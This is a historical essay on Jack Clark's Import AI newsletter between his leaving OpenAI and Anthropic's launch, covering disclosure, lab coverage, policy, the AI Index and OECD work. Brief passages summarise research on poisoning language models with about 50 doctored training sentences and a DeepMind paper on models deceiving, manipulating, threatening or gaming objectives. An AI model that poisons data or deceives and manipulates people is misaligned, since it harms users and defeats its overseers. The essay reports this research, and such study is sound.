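# Import AI between Jack Clark's departure from OpenAI and the launch of Anthropic, December 2020 to May 2021

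## Import AI before the departure, and how Clark left OpenAI

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research and policy. Jack Clark, who came to the field as a technology journalist, started it in 2016. For most of the next four years he wrote it while working at OpenAI, which makes the GPT language models, and where he became policy director. He left OpenAI in December 2020, and in May 2021 he told readers that he had co-founded Anthropic, a competing company. In the five months between, he kept commenting on AI companies, their safety work and the governments trying to regulate them, while working on a new venture he had not yet named to his readers.

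Before OpenAI, Clark covered distributed systems for The Register and then AI and Google for Bloomberg. His Bloomberg editor recalls in *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016* (Barr, 2025) that he called the move a terrible idea when Clark told him about it. OpenAI was then an obscure nonprofit less than a year old, and Barr could see no way for it to pay its bills beyond asking Elon Musk for more money. Clark joined anyway and stayed more than four years, working first on strategy and communications and then on policy. When Barr used to ask him how to find better AI stories, Clark would tell him to "just read the research papers", which is more or less what Clark does each week for Import AI.

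### What an issue looked like

In a typical issue from 2020, Clark summarised between four and nine papers or news events. Under each headline he put a jokey strapline, then a few paragraphs on what the researchers or companies had done, then usually a comment labelled "Why this matters". The comments often raised points that the news story had not. In *Import AI 220*, Clark passed on a report that Google had a contract to work with Anduril, a military technology startup, on a "virtual" wall at the US border. His comment was mostly about state capacity. He argued that governments had spent decades handing technical work to defence contractors who turned out to be bad at software, and now had to court younger firms. He thought such deals worth tracking partly because they would show how willing those firms' employees were to accept them.

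Every issue closed with a very short piece of science fiction by Clark, followed by a list of its inspirations. Many issues also carried a guest section, "AI Policy with Matthew van der Merwe", which Clark said he lightly edited. It appeared in six of the eleven issues from 219 to 229. Van der Merwe worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre with a strong interest in the long-term risks of AI.

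Import AI's readership in 2020 is uncertain. Clark gives a figure of 70,000 in *About*, the biographical page of his website, but he wrote that in 2024 or later. His undated description of the newsletter, which survives as a repost on bigkidlab's *Newsletters* page, gives "more than ten thousand experts", but he wrote that after Anthropic's launch too. The second figure is probably the better guide to the 2020 audience.

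### OpenAI in the autumn issues

Import AI covered OpenAI's work constantly, which would have been hard to avoid. In May 2020 the company introduced GPT-3, a large language model, which is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Other researchers spent the rest of the year testing, copying and attacking it, and Clark reported what they did.

Clark covered research that showed weaknesses in language models, and did not use the newsletter to sell OpenAI's product. In issue 215, in September, he covered a Munich team whose small system scored 74.0 on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests, against 71.8 for GPT-3. The team's system had 223 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. In November he described how to "poison" language models by hiding doctored sentences in their training data.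 About 50 of these could make a system that judges the mood of a text misread a chosen phrase between a quarter and half of the time. Some mentions of OpenAI were flattering. When Chinese researchers released a language model, Clark remarked that their paper had no study of the model's biases and pointed to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper as an example of the Western practice of including one. The guest section of issue 218 carried a job advertisement for the OpenAI team working to align GPT-3 with what its users want.

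Clark did not mention in any of these items, as posted on his website, that OpenAI employed him. He came closest in issue 214, where he put a theorem-proving result from the company under its own heading, "OpenAI Bits&Pieces", without explaining why. He disclosed smaller interests more readily. In *Import AI 219* and the issues just before it, he warned readers of "some bias" when he wrote about a working group he sat on, and put a "disclosure alert" on a report whose draft he had commented on. In *Import AI 225* and the other November issues (Clark, 2020), he mentioned his seat on the steering committee of Stanford's AI Index in a job advertisement, but did not name his employer in an item on OpenAI's music generator.

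Clark most likely assumed everyone knew he worked at OpenAI. A biography from those years, O'Reilly's *Jack Clark*, mentions both the OpenAI job and the newsletter within three sentences. Still, he had not made a habit of naming his main employer in the items themselves before he added a disclosure note in February 2021.

### Labs, self-regulation and safety

His comments on the other big companies were often sour. When Amazon gave Columbia University $1 million a year for a research centre, Clark described the money as a down payment on future graduates and a branding exercise. In November he reported on a study that found gender bias in the image-labelling services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and on an open letter from more than 200 Facebook moderators who said an experiment with automated moderation had blocked important speech and left self-harm material up.

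Clark had little faith in the industry's efforts to govern itself. In October the civil society organisation Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI, a membership body in which companies, academics and campaigners discuss the effects of the technology. Access Now said it had not seen the Partnership change the attitude of its corporate members. Clark agreed with the substance of this criticism. He wrote that many of the corporations treated the Partnership as an extension of their public relations and government affairs work, and that a single organisation could not easily cope with members so unequal in power. He had some inside knowledge, because the working group in which he had declared an interest a few weeks earlier was part of the Partnership, but he did not mention the connection this time. He also put part of the blame on the lack of informed and effective regulators, which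 he thought left bodies like the Partnership to work out the rules.

So he was pleased when some regulation arrived. In *Import AI 228*, Clark (2020) described the AI provisions of that year's US defence bill, including a national AI office, a mandate for the standards agency NIST to support a framework for managing AI risks, and a task force on shared computing power for academics. He complained that Congress had to "smuggle" these into a military funding bill. In the same issue, he wrote about Stanford hospital staff protesting against an algorithm that had put colleagues at home ahead of front-line workers for the COVID vaccine. He wrote that "if we lived in a thriving, economically just society, people might trust algorithms".

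Van der Merwe wrote most of the items on safety in the narrower sense, meaning whether very capable AI systems will do what people want. He reviewed Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* in issue 221 and predicted it would remain a classic. In other weeks he wrote about forecasting AI progress and what a Manhattan Project for general AI might look like. Clark's own items addressed safety indirectly, through systems that failed outside the laboratory, biased outputs, surveillance and, repeatedly, measurement. In issue 220, writing about a workshop he had helped to organise, he argued that measuring AI had to come before regulating it.

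Clark and van der Merwe commented separately on Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, left after it asked her to retract a paper on the risks of very large language models; she said Google had fired her. In the guest section, van der Merwe described a dilemma he credited to Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI: ethics and safety researchers have to be free to criticise the leading companies, but they also have to be close to the leading work, which increasingly happens inside those companies. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 226*, added that he had read an early draft of the paper and found it useful, and that he was "very much befuddled" by Google's attempt to suppress it, which had made it famous. GPT-3 was one of the systems the paper concerned. Clark named OpenAI as the company rolling it out but did not mention his own position there. The omission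 mattered because he was a policy director at one lab judging a rival's handling of a paper critical of both.

A week later he returned to the point when he discussed Element AI, a Canadian company that had raised around $250 million as a counterweight to the American giants and had just sold itself to the US firm ServiceNow. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 227*, regretted the sale. He argued that having so much research inside a few private firms made it harder to study how to govern and oversee AI, and that the loss of Element AI left fewer experiments in what an AI organisation could be. Within the month he had left OpenAI to take part in such an experiment himself, though his complaint about concentration makes sense without reading it as a hint of that move.

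### Issue 229

The last issue of the year appeared on 28 December, the day before OpenAI announced the first of the departures. In it, Clark wrote one of his angriest items of the autumn but did not mention his job or his plans.

Reuters reported that Google's public relations, policy and legal teams had been editing the company's research papers to make them sound more positive and to reduce discussion of its technology's drawbacks. Reuters had seen a draft of one paper on recommendation systems, the software that picks what to show people on services such as YouTube. The draft raised "concerns" that these systems can promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. According to the published version, the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The credit to Google's researchers had been removed.

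In *Import AI 229*, Clark called this censorship, both in the headline and throughout. He wrote "People aren't stupid", then repeated it twice in capitals. He argued that the public uses AI every day and knows it has problems, so a company that hides those problems is being "absurd, patronizing, and ultimately corrosive to civilisation-level scientific progress". He compared Google to priests who kept knowledge inside monasteries because they thought it too dangerous for peasants, and added that the episode wasted the researchers' time.

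Three weeks earlier Clark had been befuddled, and his tone was now clearly harsher. The facts had got worse in that time, from a quarrel over one paper to a practice that had apparently gone on for months. Leaving a corporate policy job may also have made him feel freer to attack corporate policy teams. But the opinion itself did not come from his departure, since by his own account he had made the monastery comparison on a podcast in December 2018, in the middle of his time at OpenAI.

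Clark was much gentler with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. MIRI had reported "limited progress" in 2020 on the research its leaders had been most excited about, and said they were looking for more promising paths. It estimated its 2020 spending at about $7 million and expected to spend about the same in 2021. Since 2018 it had kept new results private by default. Clark gave it credit for admitting that some of this private work had failed, and said he was excited to see it keep experimenting with what to disclose.

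Clark did not explain why he treated Google's secrecy as priestcraft and MIRI's as an experiment, but his descriptions of the two cases suggest a fair reason. MIRI withheld its results and said so, while Google published papers as research after its lawyers and publicists had reviewed them. He also pressed MIRI a little, suggesting that if its abandoned approaches were dead ends, it could publish them and save others the trouble of trying them.

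Issue 229 is hard to use in comparing Clark's writing before and after he left OpenAI, because he almost certainly knew he was about to leave when he wrote it. Staff had known about Amodei's departure since a meeting earlier in December. The other December issues have the same problem to a lesser degree, so the October and November issues are a better baseline.

### The departures

On 29 December OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. Amodei had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set the company's research direction with Ilya Sutskever. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues", whom OpenAI did not name, were planning a new project. They had told the company that it would probably involve less product development and more research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wished Amodei "and his co-founders" well and said he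 looked forward to a collaborative relationship.

Outsiders compiled a list of other departures in a forum thread titled *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Commenters noted that Clark and the researcher Chris Olah had announced their exits on Twitter. They also relayed a report from the pseudonymous writer Gwern that Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann had left, and later added Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Askell from their LinkedIn profiles, with leaving dates from December to February. All of this was second-hand, and people who left around the same time were not necessarily going to the same place. Jacob Jackson, also on the list, had his own project, and Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, announced his exit separately.

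Clark told his newsletter readers about his departure on 4 January, in *Import AI 230*. The news came third in the issue, after the defence bill and a video of dancing robots. He wrote, "I've moved on from OpenAI to work on something new with some colleagues," and said it would be a while before he had much to say about it. He promised to continue his research on assessing AI, his policy work with a range of organisations, and the newsletter, which he described as having always been a personal project. He also said the next AI Index report was on its way. He did not name the colleagues, say whether the new project was a company, give a reason for leaving, or offer an opinion of OpenAI.

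### The reasons they gave

The remark about products and research is therefore the only difference of purpose on record from the week of the announcement, and it was made public by OpenAI, the employer they were leaving. It fits the rest of OpenAI's post. The company had launched its first commercial product in 2020, a service that gave customers access to its models, and was now putting Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships together. Murati described building models into products as a way to gain experience with safe deployment. A colleague who disagreed with these priorities would have had a reason to leave, but neither Amodei nor Clark gave that reason in these announcements. In his farewell to the staff, as OpenAI quoted it, Amodei stressed agreement: "We share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity".

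One commenter in the forum thread took the loss of Amodei, Olah and Clark as a sign that OpenAI was having a worse effect on AI risk than the commenter had thought. Another responded to worries about who was left by noting that Jan Leike had just joined to lead the company's alignment team. Neither claimed to know why anyone had left.

Clark later went a little further than he had in his notice, calling Anthropic "an AI safety and research company" and OpenAI "an AI deployment company" in a self-description that bigkidlab reposted. The description repeats the old contrast between research and product and adds safety to Anthropic's side. Clark wrote it after the launch, as a founder describing a competitor, so it is weak evidence of what he was thinking in December 2020. Barr, looking back in 2025, gives no reason for the departure, but reports Clark and Amodei reminiscing about how they met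 at a conference in 2015, before either had joined OpenAI, when Clark was a reporter trying to get an interview.

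## How the newsletter covered labs, safety and policy, January to May 2021

Import AI stayed weekly after Clark left OpenAI, and most of each issue still covered new datasets, robots and faster ways to train models. The table lists the main items on labs, safety and policy from issues 230 to 239, 241, 243, 245, 247 and 251. It covers every issue from January and February but only some from March on. "Safety" here means work on whether people can understand an AI system, test it and keep it to its purpose.

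| Month | Labs | Safety | Policy | Interests declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Clark: Google's trillion-parameter model; a free dataset for copying GPT-3 | Clark: two tools for examining language models. Van der Merwe: yearly review of alignment research | Clark: US defence act. Van der Merwe: governance grants; White House AI office | Clark had left OpenAI; he co-chaired the AI Index |
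| February | Clark: OpenAI's computing cluster; billion-dollar training runs. Van der Merwe: Google's investigation of Margaret Mitchell; a language model workshop | Van der Merwe: military confidence-building; near-term and long-term camps; safety bibliography | Clark: OECD project on computing power; a US robot survey | Clark's old OpenAI job (one footnote); his place in the OECD group |
| March | Clark: a large Chinese model; Google's help for GPT-3's imitators. Van der Merwe: a conference suspends Google's sponsorship | Clark: oversight of reinforcement learning. Van der Merwe: safety podcast; safety primer | Clark: GCHQ's paper. Van der Merwe: US AI commission; chip subsidies; new UK research agency | Clark's AI Index work |
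| April | Clark: very large models at Facebook and Microsoft | Clark: DeepMind on language models' misbehaviour | Clark: European grants; an ethics checklist | Clark co-chaired the AI Index |
| May | Clark: large models from China and South Korea | None | Clark: AI-assisted hacking; an OECD survey | Clark had co-founded Anthropic; he co-chaired the OECD project |

### The OpenAI footnote

On 1 February, in *Import AI 234*, Clark reported that OpenAI was running Kubernetes, software that assigns computing jobs to machines, on about 7,500 machines, up from 2,500 in 2018. He put an asterisk next to the company's name and added a note under the item: "I used to work at OpenAI and no longer work there."

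None of the other thirteen issues has a note like it. In *Import AI 237*, Clark (2021) named OpenAI as the original maker of a simulated world for AI agents but didn't mention that he had worked there. In April, in *Import AI 245*, Clark (2021) recalled that the language model GPT-2 had become notorious partly because of how OpenAI talked about and released it. He didn't add a note there either, though the subject was much closer to his old job than the cluster software was. He was more consistent about his public roles, mentioning his own part whenever he wrote about the AI Index or the OECD.

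The footnote also covered only the job he had left. After the January notice, Clark said nothing more about his new project in the rest of the fourteen issues, though he often judged companies it would compete with.

### Large models as politics

Clark's main argument about labs in these months was that building a very large model is partly a political act. He made it on 18 January in *Import AI 232*, writing about Google's Switch Transformer. An ordinary Transformer, the kind of neural network behind GPT-3 and most other language models, uses all its parameters on every token (a word or a piece of one). Google replaced some layers with a set of sub-networks and a small router that sends each token only to the sub-network it scores highest for that token. Adding sub-networks therefore adds parameters, while the computing needed for each token stays about the same.

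Google's largest version had 1.6 trillion parameters, against 175 billion for GPT-3. Each token passes through only a small fraction of the 1.6 trillion, so the gap is less dramatic than it looks. Clark didn't mention this in January, but in April he did warn readers not to compare GPT-3 directly with Facebook's recommendation systems, the largest of which had 12 trillion parameters.

Clark admitted that it might seem odd to call the Switch Transformer political. His reason, given in one sentence, was that a tiny set of people were using a lot of capital to train systems on slices of the internet and then deploying them widely. The same reasoning applies to GPT-3. A month later, in *Import AI 236*, he passed on a prediction by Bryan Catanzaro of the chipmaker Nvidia that within five years a company might spend a billion dollars on computing to train a single language model. Clark thought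 this would cause trouble for governments and universities, which usually spread their science budgets over many small projects.

EleutherAI was a loose collective of researchers who wanted to copy GPT-3 and give the copy away. In January they released the Pile, 800 gigabytes of text for training such a model, from sources including medical papers, patents, computer code, YouTube and the Enron emails. In *Import AI 231*, Clark praised them for examining the biases in their data. He also noticed in the acknowledgements that Google had supplied computing power, and wondered whether that meant Google would stand behind whatever people later did with a free GPT-3.

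By March EleutherAI had published two working models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Google was giving the group hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing a month. In *Import AI 241*, Clark (2021) contrasted this support with the work of Google's own ethics researchers, who had published on the dangers of such models. He complained that outsiders could not tell who at Google had made the decision or whether it reflected company policy, and that the arrangement let Google help release a risky class of models without being accountable for it. Some readers took him to be judging who should be allowed computing power. He replied in the same item that he was unsure whether anyone should replicate GPT-3, and that his concern was Google's opacity.

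That is a fair complaint, but Clark was not neutral. His former employer sold access to GPT-3, and a free substitute threatened that business. An asterisk would have been more useful here than on the Kubernetes item. His view does at least seem to have been settled. In June, after Anthropic's launch, EleutherAI released a larger model that performed about as well as one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. In *Import AI 253*, Clark (2021) again called Google's unacknowledged help mysterious and said he expected flak for saying so.

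Clark was also unsure about secrecy as the alternative. In *Import AI 239*, he discussed an essay by an executive at the face-swapping app Reface, who had decided against releasing his body-swapping code after "shady organizations" responded to a demonstration. Clark acknowledged that a cynic would think the executive was defending a policy that suited his business, but he still thought AI developers were becoming genuinely worried about the consequences of their work.

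### Models from China and South Korea

The same issue covered M6, a model from Alibaba and Tsinghua University that worked with both Chinese text and images. The researchers reported results mainly for a version with 10 billion parameters, trained using code from Nvidia. Clark expected the world to end up with several gigantic models, each magnifying some cultures and shrinking others, and he asked whether Tsinghua's students would be able to use M6 or only Alibaba's staff. He also noted that the paper had no discussion of bias. He had made the same point about another Chinese model in the autumn, but this time he asked readers to send him counterexamples.

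PanGu, which he covered on 3 May in *Import AI 247* (Clark, 2021), was much closer to GPT-3 in size. It had around 200 billion parameters, and its developers had collected 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text, compared with 570 gigabytes for GPT-3. Clark pointed out, however, that they had trained the full-sized model on far fewer tokens than OpenAI used, so the similar parameter counts don't show that the two were equally capable. He was also struck that PanGu ran on Huawei's own processors and software. In January he had argued that American attempts to stifle China's chip industry were predictably pushing China to invest more in it, and PanGu was a sign that Chinese processors and software could already handle a very large training job.

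Clark covered a third case on 31 May, in *Import AI 251*. Naver, a South Korean internet company, had announced HyperCLOVA, a model with 204 billion parameters trained on a large amount of Korean data. Clark put the item under the line "The multi-polar generative model era arrives" and listed EleutherAI, PanGu and smaller efforts in Russia and France as part of the same pattern. He thought countries would care how these models represented their own culture, and quoted a machine translation of Naver's press release about having "secured AI sovereignty".

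There was some evidence for a multi-polar era, but not much. HyperCLOVA had only a press release, and Clark said he was waiting for technical details. The Russian and French models were smaller, and EleutherAI's largest at that point had less than a sixtieth of GPT-3's parameters. Clark had shown that many groups wanted a GPT-3 of their own and that a few could afford to try. This is consistent with his worry about billion-dollar training runs, since more countries could enter the race even if only one or two rich organisations in each could pay for it.

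### Google's ethics researchers after December

After criticizing Google in December over Timnit Gebru's paper and other research, Clark left most of the follow-up to van der Merwe. In the guest section of *Import AI 235* (2021), van der Merwe reported that Google was investigating Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethical AI team with Gebru. Google had locked Mitchell's email accounts and accused her of downloading and sharing company files. Mitchell had reportedly been collecting evidence that the company had discriminated against Gebru.

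Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February, and the next two issues did not cover it. Van der Merwe mentioned her departure on 8 March, in issue 239, when he reported that FAccT, an academic conference on fairness in computing, had suspended Google's sponsorship. He wrote that Google had forced out both Mitchell and Gebru "earlier this year", though Gebru had left in December, as he had correctly reported a month earlier.

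Clark himself mentioned the two researchers only in passing, both times in issue 241. One mention was in his item on Google and EleutherAI, and the other was in an item about ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs whose curators had just blurred the faces in it. Vinay Prabhu, who had co-written an earlier critique of such collections, accused the curators of erasing that critique from the record. Clark found "some apparent merit" in the charge and saw the same kind of rift between groups of researchers as in the Google cases. Nothing in these issues explains why he wrote less about Google's treatment of the two women than he had in December. He probably wasn't just going easy on the company, since he criticized it over EleutherAI.

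### Safety, and the end of the guest section

Clark's own safety items were mostly about how little anyone knew about what language models could do. In issue 231 he covered Ecco, a free tool that shows which words in a prompt most influenced a model's output and which artificial neurons responded to them. He compared language models to big aliens that had landed on earth and begun helping with search engines and fan fiction. A week later he wrote about Robustness Gym, a testing kit from Stanford, the software company Salesforce and the University of North Carolina. In tests of seven systems that summarise text, most were bad at picking out thinly scattered information, some relied too heavily on the start or end of a text, and systems built in different ways tended to make the same mistakes. Clark called the findings "kind of useful" and wanted more and better tests. He argued that a model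 that can produce almost any text has too many possible behaviours for a developer to know in advance whether it is safe for a given job.

In issue 230, in January, Van der Merwe recommended a long annual review of alignment research by the forum writer Larks, then in its fifth year. He also reported on the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that had given $132 million since 2015 to work on AI risk. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, had listed AI governance work that he believed had improved the odds of advanced AI turning out well, and the list included Import AI. Van der Merwe called this "a source of pride". The listing shows that the newsletter mattered to an important funder in the field, although Muehlhauser's belief is hard to check.

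Issue 234 had three of van der Merwe's safety items. He pointed readers to a bibliography of technical safety research by Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel. He also summarised proposals for the incoming Biden administration to reduce the danger of a military accident involving AI. They recommended confidence-building measures, like those the United States and the Soviet Union used to avoid an unintended nuclear war. For AI, these might include sharing information, inspections and limits on the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems. He thought this very sensible, since no country wants an accidental disaster.

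He was less patient with a paper on the split between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study its long-term risks. The paper proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who disagree on theory set aside their differences to pursue a practical goal they share. Van der Merwe agreed that the split was partly overstated and could become self-fulfilling. But he noticed that he had now summarised a paper on reconciling the two camps every February for three years. He wasn't sure how many more the field needed, and he wanted to see people actually try it.

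His section ran in nine of the eleven issues from 230 to 239 and 241, more often than in the autumn. In *Import AI 238* (Clark, 2021) he recommended a new podcast of interviews with safety researchers, and in issue 241, on 22 March, a primer on AI safety from CSET, a Washington think tank. Issue 241 has no farewell, but issues 243, 245, 247 and 251 have no guest section, so the section most likely ended in late March or early April, unless it ran again in one of the missing issues. Two earlier gaps, in January and February, each lasted one issue.

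Van der Merwe had written six safety items in those nine sections. The four later issues contained only one, but it was longer than any of his. In *Import AI 243*, Clark (2021) described a DeepMind paper on how language models might go wrong. Some of the causes lay in training, because developers could not fully clean text taken from the web and language models would produce more and more of that text. Users could also give a model inputs unlike those in its training data. The DeepMind researchers worried that a model might deceive people by withholding facts, manipulate or threaten them, produce harmful content, or satisfy its objective literally but not as intended. Clark remarked that they offered few solutions beyond asking more people to work on the problem.

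Clark wrote about alignment himself, but the newsletter lost van der Merwe's regular short pointers to reviews, podcasts and reading lists by alignment researchers.

### Governments

The year's policy coverage began with the defence bill, whose AI provisions became law when Congress overrode Donald Trump's veto on New Year's Day. Clark welcomed the provisions because he thought public money would help the government to use AI and to understand it, but he again regretted that they had needed a military bill to pass. In *Import AI 233* (Clark, 2021), Van der Merwe reported that the White House, days before Trump left, had set up an office to coordinate the government's AI work. In March he summarised the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, whose members wanted non-military spending on AI research to rise from $1.5 billion to $32 billion a year. They also wanted the United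 States to embrace autonomous weapons, while keeping human judgement in any decision to kill.

Clark himself covered GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It had published a paper on how it hoped to use AI to spot malicious software, find adults grooming children online, map trafficking networks and detect foreign disinformation. GCHQ wanted people to authorise any action based on a system's findings. Clark was mainly interested in why a spy agency would publish such a paper. Most of the investment and talent was in private companies whose salaries governments could not match, so GCHQ had to court outsiders. He had made much the same point about state capacity when writing about border surveillance in the autumn. He had less to say about the agency's own surveillance. Few people would object to the uses GCHQ listed, and he didn't ask about the uses it had left out.

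Europe got less attention. In April Clark welcomed about $1.8 million in grants from the European AI Fund to sixteen organisations, including Access Now, which had quit the Partnership on AI in October. A few weeks later, in *Import AI 248*, Clark (2021) put an increase in Australian AI funding in his headline. Between the two, on 21 April, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would ban a few uses of AI and put strict duties on the makers of systems it classed as high-risk. It was the most ambitious attempt yet to do what Clark had been asking of governments, but neither issue 247 nor issue 251 has an item on it. He may have covered it in issue 246, which came out five days after the proposal and is not among the fourteen.

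## Measuring AI for governments: the AI Index and the OECD projects

Much of what Clark wanted from governments depended on information they lacked. If officials do not know how many firms use AI, how well the systems work or whom they harm, they have to rely on what the companies selling the systems tell them. Clark argued in Import AI that public bodies should measure AI themselves. In the months between leaving OpenAI and Anthropic's launch, he also worked on measuring AI at Stanford's AI Index and on two projects at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its member governments on policy.

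### The case for measurement

In issue 235, in February 2021, Clark repeated his argument from the autumn that measuring AI had to come before regulating it. His example was a proposal by Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, for a yearly survey of the technology in American workplaces. The US government had run a Survey of Manufacturing Technology in the 1980s and 1990s, until budget cuts ended it. Seamans wanted to bring it back and ask each workplace yes-or-no questions about whether it used technologies such as robots, machine learning and cloud computing. The answers would show which industries and regions the technology was changing.

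Seamans also pointed to French data in which companies that added robots created more jobs. This doesn't settle whether robots create jobs overall, because those companies may have been growing anyway, or may have taken business from competitors that then laid people off. An official survey would cover the competitors too, which is a good reason to conduct it.

While at OpenAI, Clark had co-written *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), which reported on a workshop of more than 150 experts at Stanford in October 2019 and listed six difficult measurement problems. The first was that people disagree about what counts as AI, which makes it hard to compare figures for AI companies, jobs or spending. The other five concerned technical progress, publication data, economic effects, social effects and the risks of systems already in use. The economist Susan Athey told the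 workshop that the outcomes people care about often arrive too late to guide a decision. Researchers therefore need short-term measures that predict those outcomes, but improving a short-term measure can make the long-term outcome worse.

In August 2021, Clark and Jess Whittlestone, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, turned the argument into a proposal in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Clark signed as a member of Anthropic, where he was by then recruiting people to do similar measurement work. They pointed out that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but deal with AI mostly by calling in experts when a question comes up.

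They wanted governments to repeatedly test AI products that were already on sale. Their main example was facial recognition. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial systems worked less well for some combinations of gender and skin type, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found large differences between demographic groups. Both were occasional audits, whose results can become outdated as companies update their products.

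Whittlestone and Clark also wanted governments to follow AI research by counting papers, tracking scores on standard tests, and estimating how much data and computing power the leading systems used. Some of the most useful measures would combine existing ones. For example, the ImageNet photographs have harder variants, including a set of cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of the same things. If scores rise much faster on the original than on the variants, image recognition is becoming more capable without becoming equally robust. A government might then fund research on robustness.

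Governments would set the goals and keep the core data and tools, though universities or companies could do some of the work. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects, such as a national record of harms caused by AI or a count of the systems doing particular jobs. Each would meet a need that part of government had already identified. They feared that a government might otherwise set up a measurement office whose results never reached the people making decisions.

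Whittlestone and Clark's proposal had a serious gap, which they acknowledged only in a footnote. Governments would examine what was commercially available and would not seek more information from a company than an ordinary customer could get. A customer learns nothing about a model that a company has trained but not released. Whittlestone and Clark suggested estimating the computing power behind new systems from research papers, but a company can stop publishing the figures. They did allow for industry and government to share information about security threats confidentially.

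### The 2021 AI Index

The AI Index was already doing some of this work, though it was based at a university. Clark directed it with Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. The edition Clark had promised his readers in January came out in March.

The AI Index (2021) lists Clark's affiliations as the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental body. The workshop paper, six months earlier, had listed his affiliation as OpenAI. Clark and his colleagues had not yet announced Anthropic, so readers could not tell from the report that one of its two directors was starting an AI company.

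The Index team relied heavily on data from other organizations. Elsevier and Microsoft supplied figures on publications, LinkedIn and the analytics firm Burning Glass supplied figures on jobs, and NIST helped with facial recognition. The team also did some analysis and ran surveys of its own. It sent 73 universities a questionnaire about their computer science departments, but only 18 completed it. It also asked more than 140 readers what to improve, and published the raw data so that others could check the charts.

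Some of the findings supported Clark's worry that AI was becoming concentrated in a few companies. In 2019 about 65 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry, up from 44.4 per cent in 2010. Private investment in AI grew by 9.3 per cent in 2020, while the number of newly funded companies fell for the third year in a row. The number of AI papers posted online before peer review rose from 5,478 in 2015 to 34,736 in 2020.

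Whether China or the United States led depended on what the team counted. China received 20.7 per cent of citations to AI journal articles in 2020 and the United States 19.8 per cent, which the team listed among the report's main findings. The United States led in citations to conference papers, which matter a great deal in AI, with 40.1 per cent to China's 11.8 per cent.

The team wrote that it was surprised by how little data it could find on AI ethics. It counted 117 sets of AI principles issued since 2015, 3,047 news articles from 2020, and conference papers with ethics-related words in their titles. These figures measure how much people discussed ethics, but not whether any AI system treated people fairly. The one exception the team mentioned was NIST's study of bias in facial recognition. The report is also inconsistent about the number of principles documents from Europe and Central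 Asia, which it gives as 52 in the main text and 44 in a highlighted extract beside it.

The team argued that policymakers find it easier to manage what they can measure, and that researchers should therefore quantify ethical concerns where they could. Clark followed up later in the year by using issue 269 to look for contractors who could devise metrics for ethics and alignment.

### Classifying AI systems

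At the OECD, Clark co-chaired a group that was trying to give officials a common way to describe AI systems. A self-driving car and an algorithm that recommends videos to children raise different problems, but a law that refers only to "AI" covers both. The group began meeting in February 2020, while Clark was still at OpenAI. His co-chairs were Marko Grobelnik of the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia and Dewey Murdick of the think tank CSET. The OECD described the group's first draft as having four dimensions: context, data and input, AI model, and task and output.

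The OECD opened the draft to public comment on 31 May 2021. The same day, in issue 251, Clark asked his readers to comment on it and to try classifying some systems in a survey. He pointed out that people at large technology companies could respond anonymously: "Don't let your policy/lobbyists/PR folk have all the fun here". He told readers who opposed any regulation that it would still be useful to have public knowledge about AI that the private sector had not entirely defined.

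The OECD (2022) published the final framework the following February, now with five dimensions. It includes several worked examples, and the table shows a simplified version of the one for a system that helps a bank decide whether to make a loan.

| Dimension | What it covers | The credit-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | Who uses the system, whom it affects and whether they can refuse | Bank employees use it; it affects consumers; nobody can opt out; it could affect equal treatment |
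| Economic Context | The industry, the purpose and how essential the service is | For-profit finance, broadly deployed; a disruption would affect essential services |
| Data & Input | Where the data comes from and whether it is personal | Expert rules, applicants' details and payment records; identifiable people; unknown quality |
| AI Model | How the model works and who owns it | A proprietary mix of human-written rules and statistics that changes with use |
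| Task & Output | What the system does and how independently it acts | It forecasts repayment and acts only if a person agrees |

Anyone reading this, including a regulator who doesn't understand the algorithm, can quickly see three possible problems: customers cannot avoid the system, it may discriminate against them, and the quality of its data is unknown. The framework does not cover how dangerous the system is or what anyone should do about it. The OECD left risk assessment for later work.

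People & Planet was the main addition after the consultation. In *What do AI systems and cows have in common?*, an OECD post by the project's leaders, Grobelnik credited the public comments for the addition, since most had asked for a clearer focus on people. The final version also moved the question of whether a system could replace workers to People & Planet. In June 2021 the OECD (2021) had listed it under task and output, next to technical questions about what the system did.

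The survey showed how hard the framework was to use. The OECD received more than 850 responses, but only 151 people finished classifying one of the seven sample systems. In separate tests, the OECD (2022) found that people were much more likely to give up on this framework than on a simpler one with two dimensions. Those who finished the survey agreed fairly well about whom a system affected, but less well about technical matters. On average, only 56 per cent gave the same answer about how autonomous a system was, which a regulator would want to know. In response, the group reworded some questions and marked others as optional unless good information existed.

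The framework also worked better for specific products than for general-purpose models, which Clark wrote about most. To classify GPT-3, the experts had to treat it as a creative-writing tool, and even then they entered "any" for its business function. They acknowledged that using it to give medical advice would require a different classification. They also wrote that GPT-3 could take in 2,048 characters of text, even though their group's co-chair, Clark, had been OpenAI's policy director. The limit was 2,048 tokens, which is several times as much text.

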